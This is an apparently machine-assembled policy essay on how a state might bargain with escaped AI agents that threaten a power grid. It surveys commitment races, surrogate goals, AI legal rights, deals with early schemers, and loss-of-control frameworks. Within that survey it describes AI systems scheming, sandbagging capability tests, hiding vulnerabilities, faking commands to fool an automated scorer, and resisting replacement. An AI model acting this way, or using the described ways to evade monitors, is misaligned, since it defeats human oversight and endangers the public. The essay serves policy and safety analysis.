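An opponent that expects the state to bind itself never to yield has a reason to bind itself first to carrying out its threat. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this incentive applies to any agent that judges its choices only by their consequences. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and it will give in to threats it believes unless it worries enough about its reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

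The outcome of such a race depends on the order in which the sides learn of each other's commitments. A government could pass a law against concessions in the morning and still lose the race if the agents had already handed control of the breakers to their midnight program without having read the law. Neither side could then back down, even though each had acted sensibly on what it knew.

Two sides can end up at war even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. They use different formulas for a fair division, and each treats any demand for more than its formula allows as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war because both are bound by their earlier resolutions.

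Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent system may not see this coming, because the race rewards early commitments and the system may make them before it has thought much about game theory. Damaging threats are rare in most human societies, but he expects AI systems to find extreme commitments easier, because they may be able to alter their own code and show others that they have done so. People may also find it harder to retaliate against AI systems. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and he gives arguments rather than observations.

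A waiting period could reduce the danger that the two sides bind themselves to incompatible commitments. Each side would announce a commitment that became binding only after a day, and could withdraw it on learning that the other side's was incompatible. Both sides would have to accept these rules before the crisis, and each would still want to decide last.

The race also weakens the case for never yielding. A commenter on Samin's essay points out that the threatener has the same incentive to attack whatever the target does as the target has to refuse whatever the threatener does. The theory does not show that the target will win. Cooperation among targets might favour refusal, but speed might favour the threatener, since governments are usually slow to bind themselves and an AI system might do it in seconds.

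An AI system could also refuse to give in to the government's threats. Samin holds that punishment threatened only to change behaviour would not work on smarter agents. If he is right, warning the agents that the state will destroy their servers might fail for the same reason that the state wants to refuse the agents' threats. Another commenter replies that a state has its own interest in punishing, because punishment discourages others. The agents would then have reason to expect the state to carry out the punishment if they ignored the warning. Denial avoids this dispute, because manual control of the breakers works whatever policy the agents follow.

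### Commitments with conditions

Commitments can also depend on what the other side does. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who each choose a program to bargain for them. Alice's program might demand everything if it could prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it might insist on at least half and fight if they disagreed. Such a program doesn't have to commit to a single demand or give in to whoever commits first.

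Bargaining starts once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. It ends when the programs make compatible demands, or when they lock in incompatible ones and each agent carries out its plan for that case, which may be to fight. Before bargaining starts, an agent can commit fully or partly, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare. An agent that commits partly might hand the remaining decisions to a successor that must follow certain rules.

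An agent might close a communication channel to protect itself. If Bob expects an early commitment to influence Alice, he has a reason to make an extreme one. Alice can remove that reason by showing that she will not see his commitment until she has made her own. A government could similarly refuse to receive the AI agents' messages until its legislature had set a policy. DiGiovanni notes that Bob may do the same, and both may then commit without knowing what the other has done. The government would also miss any acceptable offer made in the meantime.

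The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. It has only two agents, so it leaves out how a bargain affects anyone watching. None of these assumptions fits well when a state faces hidden copies of an AI system. The model is still useful in one respect, because it does not assume that the two sides correctly predict each other or reach an equilibrium. A government could use it to decide what to settle before a crisis and what to leave open, but not to predict who would yield.

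Making commitments conditional does not necessarily prevent them from conflicting. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a hypothetical case in which two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit before either finds out. Each could promise to lower its demand if the two conflict, but might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

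### Redirecting a threat to a harmless target

If the two sides cannot reliably avoid a clash, they might be able to make it less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a commission it trusts to bargain well. If both commissions send an army to claim the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

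The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only a leader, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same strategic choice as before, so they should press or drop the claim in the same circumstances. If there was a 10 per cent chance of war, there is now a 10 per cent chance that two leaders make rival claims in a desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change that is certain to leave every party at least as well off. The parties do not have to estimate the chance of a clash or agree on a fair division. The improvement depends on the commissions making the same choices under the new instructions as they would have under the old ones, and on each country giving the new instructions only if the other does.

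A surrogate goal is a goal that one side adopts to redirect a threat. In an example from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres wide to exist. Bob can now demand the money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

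The same idea can be worked through for the grid case. Suppose that the government connects a disused substation, which supplies nobody, to the network. It commits itself to treat a threat against this substation exactly as it would treat one against the real grid. It yields 20 per cent of the time, and destroying the substation costs the agents 1, as a blackout would. The agents expect the same result from either threat, but the government does much better from the new one:

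| | Threat to the real grid | Threat to the disused substation |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss if it yields | 10 | 10 |
| Government's loss if it refuses | 100 | 1 |
| Government's average loss per threat | 82 | 2.8 |
| Agents' average gain per threat | 0 | 0 |

The agents must lose slightly less by attacking the substation than by attacking the original target, or they have no reason to switch. If they lose much less, threats become profitable. If an attack on the substation reduced their payoff by 0.5, the agents would gain 0.4 from each threat on average, and the government would have to cut its chance of yielding to about 11 per cent. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to leave threats about as attractive as they were. Making them less attractive could give a threatener a reason to punish the target for adopting the surrogate goal, by attacking what the target really values.

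He also recommends a target that can grow, such as a sphere, so that a threatener can raise the stakes without adding the original threat to the new one. The agents in the grid case already have access to the real breakers and could threaten them as well. Even if the plan works, it does not prevent extortion, because the government still hands over the servers when it yields.

### Why a state would struggle to redirect threats

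Baumann thinks people would find it hard to change their goals deliberately and that the method suits advanced AI systems better. He mentions the burning of flags or holy books as a possible human parallel, since people react strongly to it although it does little material damage, but he calls the comparison debatable. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a precedent with important differences. No government has announced that it would make the same concessions to save a disused substation as to save a working grid. Voters would ask why the government had given hostile agents computers to protect a building nobody needed, and the agents could foresee that the government would abandon the policy.

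The change also alters the government's incentives. Once the agents have moved their threat to the substation, the government would do better to refuse every time, since it would lose only the substation. The agents would foresee this too and go back to threatening the real grid. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as moral hazard, as when an insured driver takes less care. Other parties will accept a safer form of conflict only if they expect that it won't make their opponent bargain harder. The government would have to show that its chance of yielding was still 20 per cent, which is difficult because its decisions depend on elections and public anger.

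Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that private information is another obstacle, because both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive the substitute threat is compared with the original. In the worked example, the government would have to guess the values given as 0.5 and 1.

A government could avoid some of these difficulties by giving the bargaining to an AI system built with the surrogate goal. Jesse Clifton and other researchers have worked on a more general version, described by the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which the target changes only how it responds to threats and not what it values. The target must be as likely to yield to the harmless threat as to an equally credible original one. The opponent would have to be able to verify this, and the government would have to trust one AI system to make concessions to another.

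Promises that either side can check by watching what happens may be more practical. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements that rest on such promises, including disarmament, in which a player gives up certain actions. A government could promise not to shut down servers by surprise while talks continued, and the agents could promise not to touch hospital supplies. Each side would see a breach soon after it happened, but either could still break its promise if a single breach were enough to achieve its aim.

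### Can a government adopt a policy that an AI would believe?

Governments are opaque and inconsistent. A minister may promise to refuse, a court may order something else, and the grid operator may quietly pay. An AI system that predicts well would forecast what all of them would do, rather than rely on the minister's promise. Governments have broken such pledges when refusing became too damaging, so an accurate forecast could make a strict public policy less convincing.

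One possible reply is that governments do not need to be transparent, because confusion can have the same effect as a random draw. Agents that think there is a 20 per cent chance of a concession have the same reason to hold back whether that chance comes from a random draw or from a divided cabinet. A commenter on Samin's essay suggests being unpredictable to the opponent without being truly random, and gives nuclear deterrence as an example. This works only if the agents cannot tell when the government will concede. A truly random draw has no pattern for them to discover, but if the government yields only when hospitals would lose power, they can choose targets that would cut power to hospitals.

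Officials could hardly use a random draw to decide whether to yield to a threat. Another commenter asks how anyone could follow the rule without being accused of gambling with lives. If a government refused because of a draw and thousands of people then died, few voters would accept that the odds had been right. A government that drew "refuse" would also want to ignore the result, because it would lose 100 by refusing and only 10 by yielding. It could leave the draw to a machine that nobody could overrule, but that would create the kind of irreversible commitment that makes races dangerous. The rule is more realistic for small, frequent threats, such as ransom demands over data, than for a single threat of catastrophe.

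The agents may also carry out a refused threat to make later ones more believable. If the reputation they gain is worth 0.5 to them, their net loss from carrying it out falls from 1 to 0.5, and the government can yield no more than 11 per cent of the time. If it is worth more than 1, they gain by carrying out the threat even when the government always refuses. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, accepts that ruthlessness can bring fear and respect, but expects the effect on a threatener's reputation to be harmful in most cases, though with little certainty. A reputation for carrying out threats is also worth less if future targets will refuse, so governments could reduce its value by refusing together. A government that regularly gave way would make that reputation more valuable to agents threatening its neighbours.

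No one knows whether an AI system in a crisis would reason in any of these ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, in its experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background. A government should therefore be wary of a policy that works only if its opponent follows a subtle argument.

Preparing so that refusal does less harm requires much less of both sides than a pledge, a random draw or a changed goal. If crews could restore power so quickly that a blackout would do less harm than the concession, officials deciding on the day would refuse without any of those measures, and agents able to predict the officials would know they would refuse.

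## What could each side offer, and why would the other believe it?

Crews that can restart a power grid by hand reduce the harm of refusing a hostile AI system's demands, but they don't remove its agents from the network, so a government may still prefer a settlement. The terms discussed here are proposals, and the arguments for them rest mostly on models and analogies.

The government in the grid case could store the agents' weights instead of deleting them, let the agents use a fixed amount of computing power, or put money in trust to advance their goals. It could also give them legal standing, which would let them own property and go to court. In return, it would want them to give up their access to the grid, reveal where their copies are, and let inspectors examine their servers.

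| Term | What the other side can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps some servers running | Whether they are running now | That they will still be running next month |
| Government stores the weights | Very little, because a stored copy does nothing | That the copy exists and nobody will delete it |
| Government puts money in trust | The transfer, if the agents can rely on bank records | That the trustees will spend it as agreed |
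| Government grants legal standing | The text of the law | That courts will apply it and legislators will not repeal it |
| Agents return access | That known passwords and routes no longer work | That no hidden route remains |
| Agents disclose their copies | That each copy on the list exists | That the list is complete |
| Agents accept inspection | What runs on the servers they name | What runs anywhere else |

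The government can most easily trade for information that it can test. If the agents explain how they broke in, engineers can try the same method and know within hours whether the explanation is true.

Distrust on both sides can rule out a deal that both would otherwise accept. Suppose the agents would give up their access for anything worth at least m, and the government would pay up to M, and each must act before it knows whether the other will keep its word. If the agents see a chance p that the government will pay, they will ask for at least m/p. If the government sees a chance q that the agents will comply, it will offer at most qM. A deal is possible only if

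m ≤ pqM.

If M is 100 and both p and q are 0.5, a deal is possible only if the agents will accept 25 or less. If engineers can test what the agents are selling before the government pays, q rises to 1 and the limit rises to 50. A payment that the agents can use at once and that nobody can take back would raise p as well.

Small, quick exchanges need the least trust. But the offers that AI agents could believe most easily, such as computing power to use as they like, could also help them copy themselves and grow stronger. Storing the agents' weights would give them almost no power, but they would have to trust the government to keep the weights.

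### Property and contracts as a way to keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage it. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal aims to protect people and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its developer's goals, the developer has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The police and courts would support the developer if the old system resisted, so that system has a reason to treat the government as an opponent too.

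Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it. For the AI system, it means permanently removing people's ability to interfere. The table gives the humans' payoff first:

| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
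| Humans ignore the AI system | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. The numbers are invented, and the result depends only on their ranking.

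A law could instead forbid people from deleting AI systems but still let owners make them work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient system would then get a payoff of 1,500 and humans would get 3,500. This is more than the system would get by rebelling and more than humans would get by leaving it alone.

This arrangement is fragile. If the payoff from attacking an opponent that holds back were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the system more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. Every protection also requires humans to give something up, so the system would expect them to withdraw the protection eventually.

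Trade is different because both sides gain from it. A state and an AI system can make small contracts, such as one exchanging computing time for a vaccine design, and a court can award damages if either side breaks one. They cannot rely on a contract not to fight, because the winner of a fight could destroy the courts that would enforce it.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking an unprepared opponent. An attack would end the trading, so a side that expects trade to continue has a reason not to attack.

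Owning property would also make AI agents easier to deter, because they would have something to lose. A court could fine them or bar them from some kinds of business, with small penalties for small offences.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as keeping records of how a system uses computing power and giving regulators copies of its weights. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, because each could upset the balance that makes trade worthwhile.

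### How far does the argument for rights reach?

The count of 1,667 trades assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades are needed, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If each side values every trade at 99.9 per cent of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. The percentage has to be above 99.94 for endless trade to be worth more than an attack.

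Larger or more frequent trades would make this easier, because less time would pass between gains. A risk that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience. If the agents think the government has a 0.1 per cent chance of shutting them down after each trade, they too will value the whole series at only 3,000.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after the reform, because neither side wants to be the only one trading. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to trade too. If peace is worth 14,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that a law granting rights would help by showing AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

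The peaceful outcome also requires that neither side knows when the trading will end, because on a known last day neither has future trade to protect. A deal that keeps the agents' servers running for exactly 30 days would have this weakness.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. None of these trading partners could copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years, as an AI system might.

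Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain a system that risked nothing by fighting people and gained nothing by trading with them. People must also have something the system wants to buy. A system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, but one short of energy might prefer to take the energy people need to live.

Rights could also help a system buy the computing power or weapons it needs to reach that level. Their answer is that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. This assumes that the prisoner's dilemma correctly describes the situation. They chose it partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. If a system without rights would probably have remained under control, giving it money could create a new danger.

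The delay could also make things worse, because people would eventually face a stronger opponent. Salib and Goldstein hope the duties they propose would prevent this, but a regulator could enforce those duties only against copies it knew about.

Proponents of AI rights would rather grant them too early than too late, since nobody may notice when systems become powerful enough to need them. The reform needs legislation and a record of successful trades, so it comes too late for a government already in the grid case. It would have been most useful earlier, when it could have given agents that wanted servers a lawful way to rent them.

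### Deals with systems that are still weak

A developer could make a more modest bargain without a change in the law. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris suggest paying misaligned AI systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. Schemers are misaligned systems that secretly work against the people in charge of them. A schemer that could probably take over the world would have little reason to accept such a deal, but an earlier, weaker one might have no better option.

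The version Redwood Research published begins with a scenario set in March 2028. An AI company has automated software engineering, and each AI agent is about ten times as productive as the person it replaced. The safety team has to prepare for a more capable model without knowing whether the current one is scheming. If it is, its cooperation could be very valuable, because it might know how it hid its conduct and what its successor could do.

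The early schemer has its own reason to help. Like the imaginary LLM-X, it may fear a successor with different goals, and both it and its developers would lose if that successor took over. This common interest is stronger than any interest that the agents in the grid case share with the government, unless those agents also fear a rival system.

A developer could bargain with a model for evidence of misalignment, useful work, or a promise not to attempt a takeover. Evidence is the easiest to check. A model that has deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous skills can demonstrate its real abilities, and one that has concealed vulnerabilities in the company's software can point them out. Useful work is harder to judge, because a scheming model could sabotage safety research in ways that reviewers would take years to notice. A promise not to attempt a takeover is the hardest to check.

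There may be little time to make such deals. While ordinary controls work, the developer can get most of what it wants without offering anything in return. Once a system can defeat those controls and expects to win a conflict, the developer may be unable to offer enough. If capabilities jump suddenly, there could be almost no time between these two situations. How much the developer must offer also depends on the system's chance of escaping without a deal, so better security and monitoring reduce both the size of the offer required and the need for a deal.

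A model that admits to scheming risks being retrained, so a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests letting a model think about the offer in a scratchpad that it can confirm is private. A developer could also tell every model, aligned or not, to negotiate as though it were misaligned, so that the developer could not infer that a model is misaligned from its willingness to talk.

In a more ambitious design, each side would choose an AI delegate, and the two delegates would negotiate inside a sealed computer system. The delegates could use secrets that neither side would tell the other directly. Only the agreement would leave the system, and the operators would then erase both delegates' memories. In the grid case, the agents' delegate could list every route into the grid without helping the engineers close them.

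This could keep secrets from leaking, but it would not stop either side from lying. The agents could tell their delegate that they had forty routes when they had two. The delegates would need a way to test such claims, perhaps by trying each route on an accurate copy of the grid's control system. The agreement would also reveal information, since terms generous to the agents would suggest that they were strong. Both sides would also have to trust whoever built the sealed system.

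### How could the system tell that an offer is real?

A model running on its developer's computers depends on the developer for almost all its information. Developers can feed it false search results, alter its memory of earlier conversations, or train it on invented documents until it treats a false claim as true. Even a genuine offer may therefore look to the model like another test.

A capable model could still reason about whether to believe the offer. If people can make it believe anything they like, its choice makes little difference, so it may as well assume the world is roughly as it appears. It can then consider whether faking the evidence would be harder than honoring the offer. Forging an email takes almost no effort, but years of consistent public statements, court records and news reports would be much harder to forge.

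The agents in the grid case could check what they were told more easily than a model in a laboratory could. They could compare several news sites, read official records and watch whether their servers stayed on, and the government would struggle to falsify all of these at once. But they might still hold false beliefs from their training. They would also know that the government was trying to mislead them about other things, such as its search for their servers.

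Transformer reports a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton for formal honesty policies at AI companies. Companies would tag genuine offers as honest and compensate models they had deceived in safety tests. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden treats the difficulty of making credible promises as a central obstacle to deals with unaligned AIs.

The tag would be useful only if nobody ever attached it to a lie. Researchers therefore could not attach it to false offers in experiments to see how models respond to offers they believe. In a crisis, officials would be tempted to use it once in a false offer to get the agents to reveal their copies. That might end the crisis, but later systems could learn of the trick and would have reason to ignore the tag. A government should therefore decide before a crisis who controls the tag, and should not give that control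 to the people running the hunt for the agents.

### Promises from many copies

One copy's promise may not bind the others, and even copies that generally keep their word may be unreliable as a group. If 20 copies each have an independent 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In the grid case, a single copy that refuses to comply might be able to cut the power.

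The government can avoid relying on every copy by bargaining for things that work whatever the other copies do. For example, if one copy explains how the group gets into the control system, engineers can close that route to all of them. A promise from one copy that the group will not use the route may be worth very little. The government can also make a separate agreement with each copy and reward it for what it delivers.

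Officials could hold back part of the payment when they can judge the agents' conduct only over time. Suppose the agents would gain B by breaking the deal, and they believe that if they comply, the government will make a final payment of D with probability p. They have a reason to comply only if pD is at least B. If B is 10 and p is 0.5, the final payment has to be worth at least 20. Holding back payment makes the agents rely more on the government's word, and it no longer gives them a reason to comply once the government has paid.

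Alternatively, the government could make week-long agreements and renew them if the agents have complied. Either side would then lose little from a single breach. But Payne's simulated crises suggest that a series of successful small deals would not justify handing over something large.

### Who can make a promise for a state?

An AI developer can offer its own resources, such as storage for the system's weights, computing power and money, but it cannot promise that the police will leave a server alone or that a legislature will not order it to delete the weights. A government would probably also object to a private company negotiating on its own with a system that was threatening the public.

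Officials are also limited in what they can promise. In the United States, an agency generally cannot commit money that Congress has not approved, and a president can often withdraw from an agreement that a predecessor made without Congress. Britain's Parliament can repeal any law an earlier one passed. Agents that knew this would give more weight to what a government could deliver this week than to its promises for the next ten years.

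Courts might not enforce such a bargain. Salib and Goldstein point out that under present law an AI system cannot make an enforceable contract, and they doubt that judges would ignore the law because recognising such a contract seemed wise. Even a law giving AI systems contract rights might not protect the bargain in the grid case. Courts in the United States and Britain generally let people out of contracts they made under an unlawful threat, such as an agreement to leave the servers on so that the agents do not cut the power.

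The settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis in January 1981 shows how two sides can make a deal without trusting each other or relying on a shared court. Algeria acted as intermediary. The United States moved Iranian assets it had frozen into an account at the Bank of England, and the money was released once Algeria confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. The US Supreme Court later upheld the main steps the president took to carry out the agreement.

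A government could use a similar arrangement with the agents, but it would be harder to operate. Algeria could see the hostages leave, but no intermediary could confirm that the agents had given up every hidden route into the grid. Iran was also a state with assets that the United States could return, while the agents would need someone to hold money for them.

If trustees ran a foundation with its own money and a duty to advance the system's goals within the law, the system could rely on the foundation instead of the developer. If the foundation existed for years before a crisis, models would also learn about it in training. Someone would need the power to sue trustees who neglected their duty. A fund for a charitable purpose would be the simplest version, because courts already enforce charitable trusts.

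*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies less on courts recognising AI systems than on particular people keeping their word. For example, a developer could sign an ordinary contract with people the system trusts, who could sue if the developer broke its promise to the system. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that legal rights would make deals easier to enforce over time but are not strictly necessary. Researchers could test which arrangement models find most convincing by offering each arrangement in experiments and keeping the promises.

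A statute could settle much of this in advance by naming the officials who may speak for the state, listing the few things they may offer, setting aside money, and letting a trustee go to court if the state failed to pay. A later legislature could repeal it, but the repeal would normally be public and take time. Agents might therefore find a statute more reassuring than a minister's private promise, which the minister could break without telling them.

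### What have developers promised?

In the best-known commitment by a developer, Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences.

Storing a model's weights should make retirement less of a loss to a model that cares about its own survival, since the company could run it again, though storage doesn't guarantee that it will. It would do little for a model that wants to get something done in the world, because stored weights cannot pursue a goal.

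Models do not have to do anything in return for Anthropic's promise, so it avoids rewarding bad behaviour and lets the company build a record of keeping its word before anything depends on that record. But the promise was not designed for agents that have escaped. Their memories, and any changes they had made to their own weights, would not be in the company's archive. If the agents in the grid case valued these memories and changes, the government would have to make a separate promise to preserve them.

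The donation that Greenblatt and Fish made on behalf of Claude 3 Opus is a small precedent for keeping a promise to an AI system. But it is weak evidence about whether a government would keep a much bigger promise after a frightening crisis, when voters might want the agents destroyed.

Pan suggests that developers could at least avoid training models to refuse deals from trusted people, because such training could make later deals impossible. A government might ask developers for the same restraint. A model that had learned to treat every offer as a trick would be hard to bargain with even when an offer was real.

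### Would payment encourage misalignment?

If misaligned systems can earn rewards for disclosing their misalignment, other systems may have a reason to misbehave or pretend they have. The reward must therefore be large enough to make confessing better than hiding, but smaller than what a system gets by behaving well throughout.

Suppose a system that never schemes receives benefits worth 5, and one that schemes and then confesses receives 4. A system that keeps scheming gets 10 if it escapes detection and nothing if monitors catch it. If monitors catch 70 per cent of schemers, continuing to scheme is worth 3 on average. A schemer then does better by confessing, and a system that has not schemed has no reason to start.

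If monitors catch only half of the schemers, hiding is worth 5 and the schemers stay silent. The developer could get them to confess by raising the payment to 6, but then scheming and confessing would be worth more than behaving well. Payment for disclosure therefore works best alongside good monitoring and cannot replace it.

A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying an AI system for an admission and more for compelling evidence. That would discourage empty confessions, but the system could cause more harm to have better evidence to sell. Capping the total payment below the benefits of good behaviour would reduce this incentive.

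Payment under threat needs a different rule. If agents confess while holding nothing hostage, the government is no worse off for refusing to pay. But if the agents in the grid case demand money for returning access, the payment would be a ransom, and the arguments about no-concessions policies apply even if officials call it a reward for information. Uber used a similar label in 2016, when it paid $100,000 to hackers who had taken its users' data and treated the payment as a reward for reporting a security flaw.

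A government that refuses to pay ransoms could still make an offer to individual copies. If the agents in the grid case were divided, as those in the Hugging Face break-in were, the government could promise to store the weights and memories of any copy that made no threats and revealed a working route into the grid. The other agents might send a false informer to reveal a route they no longer needed. The government would lose little by keeping its promise to that copy, but it should not assume that the copy had revealed every route.

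## How should governments manage the first days of such a crisis?

Officials could make these offers only after working out that they faced an AI system, which might take days. Players didn't know this at the start of the Robot Insurgency exercises, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025.

Smith and colleagues describe a game scenario with two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players advise the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside human control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world, and are taking over factories, for no known reason.

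### What the players wanted

The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI system, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

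Some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attacks. The players would have strengthened defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolated data centres that might be compromised, and prepared to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. When they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action.

All four groups wanted to be able to shut down only selected systems, counterattack the agents, and use a pre-existing back channel to China. They thought the US government was poorly equipped for a targeted shutdown. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

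The agents never communicated with the players, who had to guess the agents' goals. The players said they needed to understand the agents' motives and psychology better before they could communicate with them. Smith and colleagues drew seven capabilities and five plans from the discussions, but none includes a way to contact the agents. The closest is a proposal for rules of engagement for new kinds of threat.

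Because RAND's designers chose to make the agents silent and to reveal the culprit after a week, the exercises are not evidence that a real system would stay silent or that investigators could identify it that quickly. Each exercise lasted two hours, needed no preparation and ended before the players could see the results of their second round of advice. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, and one of the four groups had only one official. When all four groups asked for the same thing, their agreement is reasonable evidence that officials would want it and might not have it, but doesn't show that it would work.

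### What the planning frameworks cover

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers set up procedures for raising the alarm and practise them. Three other frameworks offer ways to grade incidents.

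The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts the method intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and acquiring resources without permission, and defines five warning levels above normal operation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, grade incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, so governments must invest in prevention.

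| Framework | Grades | Where the grid case might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | Levels 0 to 5, from no warning signs to a fundamental failure of control | Level 4, because one case shows several indicators, or level 5 if nothing removes the agents |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, bounded loss of control, and strict loss of control, which means human extinction | Deviation while the power stays on, bounded if there is a long blackout |
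| Gruetzemacher | Classes 0 to 2, with stronger measures at each step | Class 0 at first, which calls for close monitoring and isolating particular systems |

None of these scales measures leverage. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the grid case counts as mild until the agents cut the power, but the government has to make its most important decisions before then. The Hugging Face break-in might also reach level 4 on the Institute's scale, even though the agents demanded nothing. A government therefore couldn't tell from the level alone whether it had anyone to bargain with.

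Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents, in which a system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidental incidents, and deliberate, authorised steps for adversarial ones, because an adversarial system will adapt to whatever people do. This distinction is closer to the question of whether the government faces an opponent that can respond to threats and offers. But officials may not know the answer in the first days, because agents that seized a grid to finish a task might look much like agents that meant to defy the government.

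None of the four frameworks' summaries proposes talking to the system, and three mention communication from a system only as a danger. The Institute lists manipulation of human operators as an indicator. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might use deception or persuasion to avoid removal. An official who received a message from the agents in the grid case would find reason for suspicion in these warnings, but no guidance on whether to reply.

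### Who or what is responsible?

The agents in the grid case announce themselves, but a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could send the same message to shift the blame to an AI. People may also use AI to carry out an attack. According to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, the FBI warned in November 2026 that hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, to automate intrusions.

There may not have been an attack. In the autumn of 2026, outages hit American banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes them to patches for security flaws that AI had found. Democrats in Congress complained that the administration was slow to explain what had happened. A grid operator that lost control of some substations would also have to rule out a faulty repair.

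Technical records can mislead investigators too. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators reviewed from the Hugging Face break-in, agents made it look as though they were running one command while they ran another. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but the same trick could confuse investigators looking for the culprit.

How certain a government needs to be about the culprit depends on what it plans to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting against the right culprit does 10 units of good and acting against the wrong one does 40 units of harm. The government should then act only if it is more than 80 per cent sure, because at 80 per cent the expected good and harm are equal (0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40). Isolating a suspect data centre might do 5 units of good if the suspicion is right and 1 unit of harm if it is wrong, so being 17 per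 cent sure is enough. Officials can therefore take protective measures like this while the investigation continues.

The case for investing in attribution rests on the exercises and the Hugging Face break-in. In the exercises, attribution determined almost everything else. In the break-in, OpenAI recognised its own agents only about a week after the intrusion ended. However, no one has shown that a government could reliably tell an AI system from people posing as one.

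### What can the government disconnect?

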